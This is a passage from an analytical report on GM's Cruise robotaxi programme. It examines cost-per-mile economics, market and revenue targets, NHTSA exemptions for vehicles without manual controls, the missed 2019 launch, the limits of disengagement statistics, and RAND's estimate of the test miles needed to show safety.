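If half the miles were empty, a fare of $1 a mile and a margin of 20% to 30% would leave GM only 35 to 40 cents to spend on each mile driven, less than the thriftiest private motorists spend. Nunes and Hernandez (2020), in *Autonomous taxis & public health*, examined whether robotaxis could compete with private cars on cost. They estimated that owning a used car in San Francisco costs 52 cents a mile, against at least $1.58 for a robotaxi, according to The Truth About Cars' *Study Says Autonomous Taxis Will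 Cost Users More Than Car Ownership* (2020).

A busy fleet car does have a large advantage because it spreads its purchase price over far more miles. A $50,000 car that lasts 400,000 miles costs 12.5 cents a mile, which leaves GM between 22.5 and 27.5 cents a mile for electricity, repairs, insurance, cleaning, depots and staff. That budget is very tight but not obviously unreasonable.

GM had good reason to try. A margin of 20% to 30% on $200,000 of revenue is $40,000 to $60,000, whereas GM's average margin of 8% on a $30,000 car is $2,400. Even if GM had overestimated that profit fivefold, a robotaxi would still earn more than a car sold to a private owner. Comparing revenue alone makes the robotaxi look better than it is, however, because its $200,000 has to cover years of running costs that private owners pay for their own cars.

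### The costs that are easy to leave out

GM knew that a robotaxi needs people and buildings to support it, since Barra's list of 15 parts includes remote assistance and operations infrastructure. Press reports of the November event don't give the cost of either.

GM's cost target depended on how rarely its cars would need remote help. The transport-planning paper's figure of $1.39 a mile is for a driver who earns $16.67 an hour and covers 12 miles in that time. If a remote worker earns the same and looks after only one car, the company saves nothing. With ten cars per worker, the cost falls to about 14 cents a mile driven, which still uses up at least half of what GM had left after buying the car. With fifty, it is under 3 cents. In 2017, nobody had run a commercial driverless fleet that could show how often the cars would need help.

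Charging and cleaning cost money and take cars off the road. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* estimates that continuous driving at 30 to 40 miles an hour can empty a robotaxi's battery in about six hours. Each depot visit also includes cleaning, safety checks and time to connect the charger. The company must either rent or buy a depot near its passengers, in dense cities where land is expensive, or have its cars drive more miles without passengers.

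Idle hours are harder to remove because demand for rides peaks in the morning and evening, so a fleet large enough for rush hour has too many cars at midday and at night. GM proposed using the idle cars to deliver parcels, but a delivery company may still need someone to carry each parcel to the door. A smaller fleet would have fewer idle hours, but riders would wait longer when demand is highest.

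With robotaxis, the operator pays for insurance instead of the driver, as it does for the car and the fuel. GM would have been the manufacturer, software developer and taxi company, with nobody else to share the blame for a crash. Conventional car insurance is priced on the risk of human drivers, so it gave little guide to what insuring the robotaxis would cost.

These objections were public while GM still planned to launch in 2019. In February of that year, Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019) described an earlier version of the analysis by Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez. They attributed much of the cost gap between robotaxis and older private cars to utilisation, which carmakers assumed would be higher than the roughly 50% that taxis achieve. They found that even much busier robotaxis could match an old car's costs only if remote operators earned well below the minimum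 wage. This benchmark is severe, because people already pay far more than the cost of an old car for a taxi, but it is the right one for GM's claim about 75% of all miles, which would require most drivers to leave their own cars behind.

There is still little evidence from 2026 on what a robotaxi mile costs. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Dividing that loss by Waymo's miles would give a misleading cost per mile, because the division also holds other businesses and a company that is expanding quickly spends heavily before its new cities earn anything. Still, the results provide no evidence yet of margins of 20% to 30%.

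Ordinary ride-hailing hasn't become much cheaper since 2017, when GM quoted $2 to $3 a mile. *Like Uber or Like Buses?* (2026), a study of air taxis, collected Uber fares for trips between Los Angeles airport and places around the region, and six of the routes cost between $1.92 and $3.90 a mile. A robotaxi company can therefore attract passengers at fares well above $1 a mile, but it would then be competing for GM's 0.1% of miles and not for the 75%.

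### A market of $1.6 trillion

Ammann said sharing and hailing services could account for 75% of the miles people drive once a ride cost less than $1 a mile, a market worth $1.6 trillion. In Fortune (2017) he had put total driving in the United States at about 3 trillion vehicle miles a year. Three quarters of that is 2.25 trillion miles, so GM was assuming an average price of about 71 cents a mile. If GM's 20% share applied to all 3 trillion miles, it would be 600 billion miles, or $600 billion at $1 a mile.

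Between those two points, the price falls by 29%, from $1 to 71 cents a mile, and the distance people travel by robotaxi almost quadruples. Such a jump is possible if $1 is just above the price at which families give up a car. But 71 cents is not far below the 82 cents a mile that a new car costs its owner, and it is well above the 52 cents for an old one. People who already own a car also compare the fare with the fuel and parking for the trip, because they have already paid for the car.

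GM's own slides also cast doubt on the 75% figure. They divide American driving into rural traffic, urban and suburban traffic, and trucks and other commercial vehicles, and none of the three accounts for more than half. A robotaxi service could not reach 75% from cities and suburbs alone. It would also have to replace trucks or carry people on country roads, where passengers are far apart and cars drive long distances empty.

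GM and Cruise also quoted generous multiples for the market's growth. GM said that $1.6 trillion was 300 times the existing market, but its slides put ride-hailing at about 4 billion miles a year. At $2.50 a mile, that is $10 billion, which makes $1.6 trillion 160 times the existing market. Vogt told Carrier Management that the market "could grow 500 or 1,000 times". If he meant distance, a thousandfold increase would be 4 trillion miles, more than all the driving in the country.

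Recent forecasts are much lower. *Robotaxis* (Kunde, 2026) reports that the consultancy McKinsey expects a robotaxi market of up to $430 billion in 2035. The top of that range is about a quarter of what GM projected for the United States alone.

GM's shares fell by about 1.6% that day, after rising 26% earlier in the year. A move of that size can have many causes, so it is weak evidence of whether investors believed the date.

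### $1 billion in 2025 and $50 billion in 2030

In October 2021, having missed the 2019 launch, GM gave investors a larger figure and a later date, saying that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030 (GM, 2021). GM's total revenue had averaged about $140 billion a year. GM planned to double this, and Cruise was central to the plan, accounting for more than half of the roughly $80 billion that GM hoped to add from connected vehicles and new businesses.

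The cost target had moved too. At the same event Ammann, by then Cruise's chief executive, said that removing the driver would quickly cut the cost of ride-hailing from about $5 a mile to $1.50, NBC San Diego reported. In 2017 GM had started from $2.50 a mile and promised less than $1 by 2025. The new cut was larger in percentage terms, 70% instead of 60%, but $1.50 was the price GM had once expected to charge at launch.

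Vogt gave the nearer target at a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2022, saying Cruise aimed for $1 billion of revenue by 2025. That was about half of what GM was then investing in Cruise each year, according to Insurance Journal's *Robotaxi Coming to Austin and Phoenix* (2022).

Neither target is easy to judge without a number of cars. Assume that each car sells 60,000 miles a year:

| Fare per paid mile | Cars needed for $1 billion a year | Cars needed for $50 billion a year |
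|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | About 16,700 | About 833,000 |
| $1.50 | About 11,100 | About 556,000 |
| $2.50 | About 6,700 | About 333,000 |
| $5.00 | About 3,300 | About 167,000 |

The assumption of 60,000 miles is generous. If half its miles were empty, a car would have to drive about 330 miles every day. That would take more than 16 hours at an average of 20 miles an hour, and more than 24 hours at the 12 miles an hour in the transport-planning paper. A fleet that worked only in city centres would therefore need far more cars than the table shows. Higher fares would reduce the number of cars needed, but fewer people would want a ride.

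In October 2021, Ammann showed investors a graph titled "exponential Cruise fleet ramp" that projected a fleet of 1 million or more vehicles by 2030. He did not discuss the figure in his talk, and GM left it out of that day's press release. A Cruise spokesman confirmed it to a reporter, saying "that's where the company believes it can be". This target is separate from GM's 2017 plan to sell a million electric vehicles a year by 2026, mostly to ordinary buyers.

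The fleet and revenue targets are consistent with each other. If a million cars bring in $50 billion a year, each earns $50,000. At $1.50 a mile, each car would have to sell about 33,000 miles a year (91 a day), which is much more plausible than 60,000. The difficulty was how fast the fleet had to grow. When Vogt spoke in September 2022, Cruise had run at most 70 driverless cars at the same time. To reach a million by 2030, it would have had to more than triple its fleet every year for eight years.

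In Creative Collaboration's *Why GM-backed Cruise’s robotaxi quest might actually work out* (2023), Vogt called the revenue goals "eye-popping" but said Cruise no longer had to prove that the technology worked or that it could be cheap. As with the 2019 date, Cruise's main evidence on cost was a rate of change. Vogt said its operating cost per mile fell by an average of 15% a month in the first half of 2023, according to GM Authority. Six months at that rate would cut the cost by about 62%. Without the starting figure, investors could not tell whether the cost was now near $1.50 a mile or still many times higher.

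EV inFocus reported that Paul Jacobson, by then GM's finance chief, acknowledged "a lot of scepticism" but said that Cruise had "not backed off the billion dollars in 2025". GM ended the robotaxi programme before 2025 began.

Waymo, the market leader, provides a benchmark for these targets. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger 2026) reports that Waymo ran commercial driverless services in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026, though the company keeps the exact size of its fleet private. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo had revenue of $372 million in the following quarterly results, so Waymo's own revenue was running at no more than about $1.5 billion a year. A target of $1 billion by the middle of the decade was therefore conceivable for a successful robotaxi company, but $50 billion by 2030 would be more than 30 times Waymo's 2026 revenue at that rate.

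## What vehicle was the fleet to be built from?

General Motors planned to build its robotaxis from the Chevrolet Bolt, a small electric car it already made at its plant in Orion Township, Michigan. GM saw factory production as its advantage over developers that fitted their equipment to other companies' cars. Barra said in December 2016 that she expected GM to be the first high-volume carmaker to build fully autonomous cars in a mass-production plant (Fortune, 2016).

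### From the assembly line to the Cruise AV

GM's first self-driving Bolts were conversions, and about 50 were on public roads by the end of 2016. GM began producing the next generation at Orion in January 2017. By June it had built 130, which joined the earlier cars in San Francisco, Scottsdale and Detroit, according to General Motors' *GM Produces First Round of Self-Driving Chevrolet Bolt EV Test Vehicles* (2017). Michigan Public's *GM unveils next-gen self-driving Bolts for public road testing* (2017) reported that Barra said GM was "the first, and to this day the only" carmaker to assemble self-driving vehicles in a mass-production facility.

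The claim of mass production was true, but it made GM's achievement sound bigger than it was. Carrier Management reported that the cars came down the same line as ordinary Bolts, and that workers then fitted the computers and sensors in another part of the plant. So the mass-produced part was the Bolt, which GM already knew how to make. GM built 130 self-driving cars in about five months, or roughly one per working day. Barra wouldn't say whether GM would build more.

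GM revealed a third generation of its self-driving car in September 2017. Vogt called it the first to meet Cruise's "redundancy and safety requirements" for driving with nobody at the wheel. He said the plant could make hundreds of thousands of vehicles a year, according to Agence France-Presse's *GM unit says it has 'mass producible' autonomous cars* (2017). The cars would still carry a safety driver, as GM lacked software that could drive them alone, and Vogt admitted that Cruise was "not across the finish line yet".

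Redundancy here means backup equipment. In an ordinary car, the driver can still turn the wheel if the power steering fails, or press harder on the pedal if the brakes lose their assistance. A driverless car has no one to do this, so it needs backup systems for steering and braking. Fortune (2018) reported Vogt as saying that the fourth generation, which GM showed in January 2018, had full backups for its computers, communications, electrical supply, brakes and other systems.

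That version carried five lidars, 16 cameras and 21 radars, according to Electronics360. GM put the price of one long-range lidar at about $20,000, and at that price five would cost far more than the Bolt itself. GM therefore bought Strobe, a lidar company in Pasadena with 11 employees, in October 2017 for an undisclosed price. Strobe was still developing a single-chip lidar, which Vogt predicted would cut the cost of each sensor by 99%, according to Fox Business' *Acquisition boosts self-driving efforts*. GM's factory didn't make the car's most expensive parts cheap, so its cost plan depended on Strobe or another supplier succeeding.

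### The car with no steering wheel

The fourth-generation car had no steering wheel, pedals or gear lever. In January 2018, GM asked NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, for an exemption to run it, and intended it for the taxi service due in 2019. GM wanted to build up to 2,500 a year for two years and keep them in fleets it controlled. The cars would drive only in mapped areas and within set limits on speed and weather, though GM expected to allow higher speeds and driving in rain and snow while the exemption lasted.

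GM had good reasons to remove the controls. Without them, passengers couldn't interfere with the driving, by accident or on purpose, and there would be no steering column to injure someone in a crash. But removing the controls also meant that the car would need a federal exemption to enter commercial service legally.

NHTSA wrote most of its vehicle standards decades ago, on the assumption that a person would be driving. GM asked for relief from parts of 16 of them. NHTSA's *General Motors, LLC—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption* (2019) sets out GM's proposed substitute for each one. Some examples:

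| Subject | What the standard requires | GM's substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Controls worked by hand or foot | Electronic commands from the driving computer |
| Rear view | Mirrors and images for the driver | Cameras, radar and lidar |
| Tyre pressure | A warning light the driver can see | A reading sent to the computer and to GM |
| Crash protection | Tests with a dummy in the driver's seat | The passenger-side test, mirrored on the left |
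| Warning sound for pedestrians | Noise when the gear selector moves to "drive" | Noise triggered by the computer |

The test procedures also needed a driver. Technicians measure stopping distance by pressing a brake pedal, but the vehicle had no pedals, so GM proposed to build test versions with ordinary controls and certify the braking performance from those.

### How an exemption works

A carmaker that cannot certify a vehicle as meeting every standard must apply for a temporary exemption under a procedure known as Part 555. It has to show that the exemption would serve the public interest and the aims of federal safety law, and it must also establish one of four grounds:

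- Meeting the standard would cause it substantial economic hardship, although it has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would help it develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- The exemption would help it develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety.
- Meeting the standard would stop it selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

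In 2018 GM argued that its car had new safety features and that it was a low-emission vehicle. The low-emission ground is easier to meet because it allows a reasonable loss of safety.

It was harder to compare the car's driving with a person's. GM could easily show that a computer receives a tyre-pressure warning as reliably as a driver sees a warning light, but no federal standard measured whether the computer would brake for the right things at the right time. NHTSA pointed out that GM's petition was the first to require it to compare a vehicle whose software made all the driving decisions with one in which a human made almost all of them.

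An approved maker may sell no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles in any 12 months, which is enough for a trial but far too few for the business GM described to investors. Cruise needed about 6,700 cars to bring in $1 billion a year at $2.50 a mile, even if each car sold 60,000 miles a year, and two years of exempt production would have yielded only 5,000. At that rate, the million vehicles on Cruise's 2021 graph would have taken 400 years. The cap also cancelled GM's supposed advantage in mass production, since a small company with a workshop could hope to build 2,500 cars a year, which is little more than 1% of the yearly output that Vogt claimed for Orion.

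GM had some reason to expect a higher cap. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised it in stages to 100,000, but the Senate never passed the bill.

NHTSA took 14 months to publish the petition, in March 2019, and gave the public until 20 May to comment. In December James Owens, its acting head, said he expected to move forward "soon — as soon as we can", according to The Truth About Cars' *GM Still Pushing Cars Without Steering Wheels, Talking With NHTSA* (2019). GM's target year ended without a decision, and GM withdrew the petition in 2020 to seek permission for a different vehicle, as Just Auto reported.

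### The Origin

Cruise and GM planned to build the fleet from the Origin, a box-shaped electric shuttle for six passengers that Cruise unveiled in San Francisco in January 2020. It had sliding doors on both sides and two rows of seats that faced each other. Because nobody would drive it, Cruise left out the steering wheel, pedals, mirrors, wipers and sun visors. GM planned to build the Origin at its Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which it later renamed Factory Zero.

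Cruise expected the Origin to cost about $50,000 at scale and designed it to last a million miles. If both figures held, the purchase price would come to 5 cents per mile, compared with 12.5 cents for a $50,000 car that lasted 400,000 miles. That saving of 7.5 cents is small next to a fare of $1.50, and a vehicle driven 120,000 miles a year would take more than eight years to reach a million miles. The $50,000 price also depended on large production volumes, which the cap of 2,500 vehicles ruled out.

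GM filed its petition for the Origin on 17 February 2022, asking for relief from nine safety standards. A new NHTSA rule on protecting the occupants of automated vehicles made three of the requests unnecessary, so GM needed relief from parts of six standards, according to the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal. GM promised that it or Cruise would own every Origin throughout the vehicle's life.

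By then NHTSA had granted one exemption for an automated vehicle, to Nuro in February 2020. Nuro's vehicle carried only goods and was limited to 25 miles per hour, so it was a weak precedent for a passenger shuttle. For the Origin, NHTSA considered requiring a report within 24 hours of any crash, and quarterly reports on mileage, traffic violations and times the vehicle stopped because it could not continue.

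NHTSA invited comments in July 2022, five months after the filing, much faster than in 2018. In September 2023 Vogt told investors that approval was "just days away", but it did not come. In November, a month after the crash that cost Cruise its permits, he told staff that GM, which had already built hundreds of Origins, would pause production.

In July 2024 GM put the Origin on hold indefinitely and said Cruise would use a next-generation Bolt. Carrier Management reported that NHTSA still had not acted on the petition after 29 months. GM took a charge of $583 million. Barra told shareholders that the change removed the regulatory uncertainty caused by the Origin's unusual design and that the new Bolt would cost much less per vehicle. Cruise had designed the Origin to make rides cheap, but at the volumes GM could now expect, an adapted private car was cheaper.

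### What changed in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA already had a separate exemption programme for research and demonstrations, but it covered only imported vehicles. The agency exempted 347 vehicles under it between 2016 and 2024, according to a letter from NHTSA to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Gullapalli (2025) reported in *NHTSA grants exemption to Zoox's self-driving vehicles* that the agency opened the programme to American-built vehicles in August 2025 and gave Zoox the first such exemption. Zoox's vehicle resembles the Origin, with no manual controls and four seats that face inwards.

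Zoox also wanted to charge fares, which required the same kind of exemption that GM had sought. NHTSA (2026) opened the application for comment in March and granted it on 30 July. The agency accepted that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met all the standards. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* confirms that the old cap of 2,500 vehicles a year for two years still applies. Zoox also needs state and local approval before it can charge fares.

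NHTSA set strict conditions for Zoox. The company must keep trained remote assistants available at all times, stay off the road in bad weather and refuse unaccompanied children under eight, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's analysis. It must also be able to order every vehicle to stop operating if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger. In return, NHTSA can widen the permission as the technology improves, without a new application. This addresses the problem that slowed GM's petitions, because the agency no longer has to settle every question about the software before the first vehicle carries a paying passenger.

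ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reported that Amazon hopes to build as many as 10,000 robotaxis a year, four times the exemption's annual cap. Efforts in Congress to update the law appear to have stalled, according to Baker Donelson. NHTSA is also working to rewrite the standards themselves. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brakes in vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the same stopping distances. It has proposed or planned similar changes for mirrors, wipers, lights and other equipment. Once these rules are final, makers may no longer need exemptions or be limited by the cap.

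Tesla has tried to avoid the exemption process, whereas GM took the more cautious view in 2018 that it needed permission. Tesla certified that its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, already meets every applicable standard, and put a small number into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the audit is examining the process and data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to the car. Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions by early November, but Rivers's *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the public version of the reply contains no information. If NHTSA accepts Tesla's reading of the standards, Tesla can build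 as many Cybercabs as it likes.

### Did the exemption hold Cruise back?

Federal safety standards cannot explain why GM missed its 2019 launch target. In its notice on GM's first petition, NHTSA wrote that the standards "do not pose barriers" to making cars that either a computer or a person can drive. Cruise's Bolts could be driven either way, so GM could have launched with them, keeping the steering wheel and leaving the driver's seat empty, as Cruise did in its driverless service in 2022.

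Cruise was not ready to leave the driver's seat empty in 2018. Every test car had a trained driver behind the wheel and a second trained employee beside them, according to General Motors' *2018 Self-Driving Safety Report*. The company said they would stay until the cars could drive safely without them. Even with a prompt exemption for a car without a steering wheel, Cruise would not have had software good enough to drive it.

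The case for blaming the regulator is stronger after 2020, when Cruise based its plans for cheap rides on the Origin. GM committed a factory and hundreds of millions of dollars to a vehicle it had no legal way to put into commercial service. Transport Topics attributes the cancellation partly to regulatory uncertainty, which matches what Barra told shareholders. Still, GM chose an even less conventional design after its first petition had made no progress for two years, so much of the risk was foreseeable.

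The delay probably also slowed Cruise's growth less than it raised the company's costs. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 of its driving systems, fewer than half the Origins GM could have built in a year under the exemption. Additional Origins would also have run on Cruise's software, and California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits before GM stopped the production line.

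## Why was there no launch in 2019?

On 24 July 2019, Cruise postponed its launch because its cars could not yet drive around San Francisco safely without a person behind the wheel. Dan Ammann, Cruise's chief executive, gave no new date. Figures published before the postponement suggested that Cruise's progress was slowing.

### Promised and actual dates

| Step | Date that GM or Cruise gave | What happened |
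|---|---|---|
| Deploying driverless cars | "Quarters, not years" (October 2017) | First driverless fares more than 18 quarters later |
| Launching large fleets | 2019 (November 2017) | Cruise postponed the launch in July 2019 |
| Permit to test driverless cars | None | October 2020 |
| First driverless tests | End of 2020 (October 2020) | December 2020 |
| DMV deployment permit | None | September 2021 |
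| First driverless rides for the public | 2019 | February 2022, free of charge |
| First driverless fares | 2019, then early 2022 | June 2022 |

The October 2020 permit covered five cars, according to Bloomberg News' *GM's Cruise Unit OK'd for Automated Tests in San Francisco*. Engadget's *GM will test fully driverless cars in SF later this year* (2020) reported that Cruise planned to start using the permit by the end of the year. Cruise did so, and this date, which it had given about two months in advance, is the only one in the table that it kept.

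Cruise charged its first driverless fares about 30 months after the end of 2019. It took the first 12 months to reach a test with an empty driver's seat, and about nine more to obtain the DMV's deployment permit. Insurance Journal's *GM, Alphabet Win California's First Autonomous Permits for Passenger Rides* (2021) reported that this permit allowed driverless rides at night in parts of San Francisco. Cruise spent most of the last nine months waiting for a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission. Ammann had hoped to have it early in 2022, according to Lee and Jin, but at the start of March Cruise still had no answer.

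Regulation explains part of the delay after 2020, but not the missed launch. The California Public Utilities Commission had no programme in 2019 that allowed robotaxi companies to charge fares, so Cruise could not have charged passengers in California however good its cars were. It could have tested driverless cars there, as Waymo had permission to do. Carrier Management reported that, as of October 2018, Cruise had not yet applied to carry passengers without a driver. Arizona would have let it charge fares, but Cruise had cut back its testing around Phoenix to concentrate on San Francisco.

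### What insiders knew in 2018 and 2019

The Information's *Inside Cruise's Bumpy Ride* (2018), based on internal data and accounts from people close to the programme, reported that Cruise's cars worked mainly in about 20 square miles of north-eastern San Francisco. Cruise had blacklisted some streets and junctions, such as those where a traffic light was too faint or two lanes merged. The detours could add 10 or 20 minutes to a trip, and some employees had stopped using the company's ride app. The cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a bush beside the road. One person with direct knowledge of the technology thought wide use in big cities was probably a decade away.

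The same article reported that moderate rain no longer kept the fleet off the road and that double-parked vehicles caused less trouble than before. The doubt was whether Cruise could deal with the remaining problems in little more than a year.

In October 2018 Reuters published a longer list of problems after interviewing eight current and former GM and Cruise employees and executives and nine outside experts. Carrier Management's version of the story quoted a GM source as saying, "Nothing is on schedule." Cruise and GM had missed their first joint deadline within a year of the purchase. Current and former employees said the cars struggled to tell whether an object was moving, so they hesitated beside rows of parked motorcycles. Two sources said the software sometimes missed pedestrians and braked for bicycles that weren't there.

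Vogt replied that new hardware and software would address these faults, and that Cruise was on track for 2019. He was right that prototypes always have faults. But a former employee recalled that Cruise's leaders had privately acknowledged in 2016 that they faced a decade-long technical challenge. This is one person's memory, and a small service could start well before the decade ended, but the account is harder to reconcile with large fleets in 2019.

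Cruise had also missed its goal of driving a million test miles a month by early 2018. In the year to November 2018 it drove 447,621 miles in California, or about 37,000 a month. The figure leaves out other states, but Cruise had by then moved most of its testing to San Francisco. The company said it would learn more from each mile on difficult streets. That is a reasonable way to find faults, but GM also needed evidence that the finished car was safe, and driving fewer miles meant collecting it more slowly.

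General Motors (2018) announced in November that Ammann would move to Cruise, which had by then grown from 40 employees to more than 1,000. *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019* (White, 2019) notes that Barra declined in April 2019 to repeat the goal of a 2019 launch.

The most damaging figures leaked in June, seven weeks before the postponement. Business Insider's *The GM-backed robo-taxi startup Cruise Automation is reportedly struggling* (2019) summarised The Information's reporting on them. Some months earlier, Cruise's cars had come close to a collision about once every 450 miles, against a goal of once every 1,000 miles by the end of 2018. Trips took 80% longer than with a human driver. Over a recent 30,000 miles of testing, the cars had braked abruptly or otherwise made passengers uncomfortable about once a mile, no clear improvement on the year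 before.

Cruise expected its system to be only 5% to 11% as safe as human driving at the end of 2019, meaning its cars would crash between 9 and 20 times as often as people do, according to The Information's *Cruise's Secret 'Apollo' Robotaxi Milestones* (2019). The estimate covers only the frequency of crashes, so a car that other drivers often bumped at low speed would score badly without being especially deadly. Still, GM had made safety its condition for launching, and by this estimate Cruise would miss it by a wide margin.

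The Information wrote that the estimate was based on calculations from 2017. This could mean that Cruise made the forecast that year, or that it made the forecast later and took only the human benchmark from 2017. If Cruise made the forecast in 2017, GM promised a launch for a date when its own engineers expected the cars to be far more dangerous than human drivers.

### Miles per disengagement

The annual disengagement reports that Cruise and Waymo filed with the California DMV each cover the 12 months to the end of November.

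| Year | Cruise's miles in California | Cruise's miles per disengagement | Waymo's miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Almost 10,000 | 54 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 131,675 | 1,254 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | 447,621 | 5,205 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | Almost twice the 2018 figure | 12,221 | 13,219 |

The figures for 2017 come from the counts in CDRinfo, those for 2018 from The Robot Report and those for 2019 from Claims Journal (2020). The DMV published each year's reports early in the following year, so when GM's executives spoke to investors in November 2017, the latest public figure for Cruise was one disengagement every 54 miles. The executives would have known that the cars had improved a great deal since then.

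Disengagement rates measure readiness poorly, partly because companies test on different streets. Cruise almost caught up with Waymo on this measure in three years, and *Cruise sees rapid improvement in self-drive data in California* (Lienert, 2020) reported Cruise's claim that it had edged ahead by the second half of 2019.

Companies decide which disengagements to count. Waymo's cars switched in and out of self-driving mode many thousands of times in 2016, but Waymo (2016) reported only 124 disengagements to the DMV. The state asked only for technical failures and takeovers needed for safety. Waymo decided which takeovers qualified by replaying them in a simulator to predict what the car would have done if the driver had not stepped in. Other companies used other methods. Bosch's reported rate was about 8,000 times Waymo's, but Harris (2017), in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*,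 pointed out that this did not make Waymo's cars 8,000 times safer.

Instructions to safety drivers can raise the number of takeovers as well as lower it. On 7 December 2017, one of Cruise's cars began to change lanes, stopped halfway through the change and moved back into the path of a motorcycle. The Information reported that Cruise then told its safety drivers to take over whenever a car tried to abandon a lane change. An order like that makes testing safer and leads to more takeovers, even though the software is no worse.

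The count also gives every event the same weight. Taking over a little early as a courtesy to a cyclist adds one disengagement, the same as taking over to prevent a death. Cruise reported a disengagement every 5,205 miles in 2018, but according to leaked data, its cars came close to a collision every 450 miles at around the same time. The two numbers use different definitions and may cover different months, but the disengagement rate was still a badly misleading measure of danger.

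Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe this as a mismatch between what a regulator collects and what readers want to know. A company can report every event accurately, and the reports still won't measure whether its car is safe. The disengagement rate also has no human equivalent, since people cannot disengage from their own driving. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) compares the best Californian result for 2019, 76 disengagements per million miles, with an estimated 4.7 crashes per million miles for American drivers. Most disengagements would not have ended in a crash, so the comparison can't show whether the cars were ready.

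Both leading companies, Waymo and Cruise, quoted their disengagement figures when they were flattering. Waymo (2019) wrote that its falling rate showed its cars were improving. A year later it called the measure irrelevant to what its system could do. In January 2020 Vogt called the idea that disengagements show readiness for commercial deployment "a myth", but within two months Cruise was using them to claim a lead over Waymo. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's objections to the measure were valid but others seemed disingenuous.

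Replaying takeovers in a simulator gives a better measure, because it counts the collisions that would have happened. Waymo's simulations for its 2015 reporting period produced 13 collisions in 424,331 miles, or about one every 33,000 miles. Brad Templeton, a former consultant to Google's project, concluded in *GM/Cruise leaks show them way, way behind Waymo* (2019) that Cruise was still an order of magnitude behind where Google had been in 2015.

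San Francisco is harder to drive in than the suburbs where Google mostly drove. Vogt had written that Cruise's cars met challenging situations there up to 46 times as often as cars elsewhere, according to Claims Journal (2018). Dividing Google's 33,000 miles by 46 gives about 700 miles, which is still better than Cruise's 450. The comparison is rough because Cruise may have defined a near-collision more broadly, but it supports Templeton's view that Cruise was well behind.

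### Where the 275 million miles come from

The obvious way to show that a car is safe is to drive it a long way and count the deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far it would have to drive. The study came out the year before GM promised a 2019 launch.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or 0.0000000109 per mile. Call this rate F. If a fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers, the chance that it gets through one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance that it gets through *n* miles is (1 − F) multiplied by itself *n* times:

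(1 − F)ⁿ

A short run without a death is likely even for a dangerous car, so it proves little. For 95% confidence, the run must be long enough that a fleet no better than human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the distance:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) = −2.996 ÷ −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

This would take about 23 years at the million miles a month that GM planned for 2018, and more than 600 years at the rate Cruise actually drove in California that year.

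The 275-million-mile requirement applies only if nobody dies. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Proving that a fleet is safer than human drivers, rather than no worse, takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock's results for three kinds of event are below, with the time each would take at a million miles a month.

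| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, with no such event during the test | 275 million miles (23 years) | 3.9 million (4 months) | 1.6 million (under 2 months) |
| 20% better than people, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion (over 900 years) | 161 million (13 years) | 65 million (5 years) |

Driverless Future argued that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and arrived at 291 million miles rather than 275 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that the usual estimates in billions of miles rely on a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection does not apply to the 275 million figure, which Kalra and Paddock derived without the approximation.

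A bigger problem is that the benchmark covers every kind of American road and vehicle, including motorcycles. A slow taxi in one city should be compared with a local benchmark, which might be higher or lower.

Two other problems make the task harder than the formula suggests. First, according to *Certified Control* (2021), a fleet's record applies only to the software that produced it, so any change to the code invalidates the evidence. That standard is too strict for small repairs, which don't make all earlier driving worthless, but Cruise was changing its software constantly. Second, the miles have to be driverless. In 2018 every Cruise test car had a safety driver, so its crash record measured the computer and the person together. Even 275 million such miles would not have shown how safely the computer drove alone.

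### Quicker ways to gather evidence

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a company can estimate their rate sooner. A fleet driving a million miles a month could show in four months that it injured people no more often than human drivers do, but only if nobody was hurt, which Cruise could not count on. The motorcyclist in the lane-change crash of December 2017, a week after GM's investor event, walked away but later sued Cruise over alleged injuries. The police blamed the motorcyclist, but a count of injuries per mile includes crashes regardless of fault.

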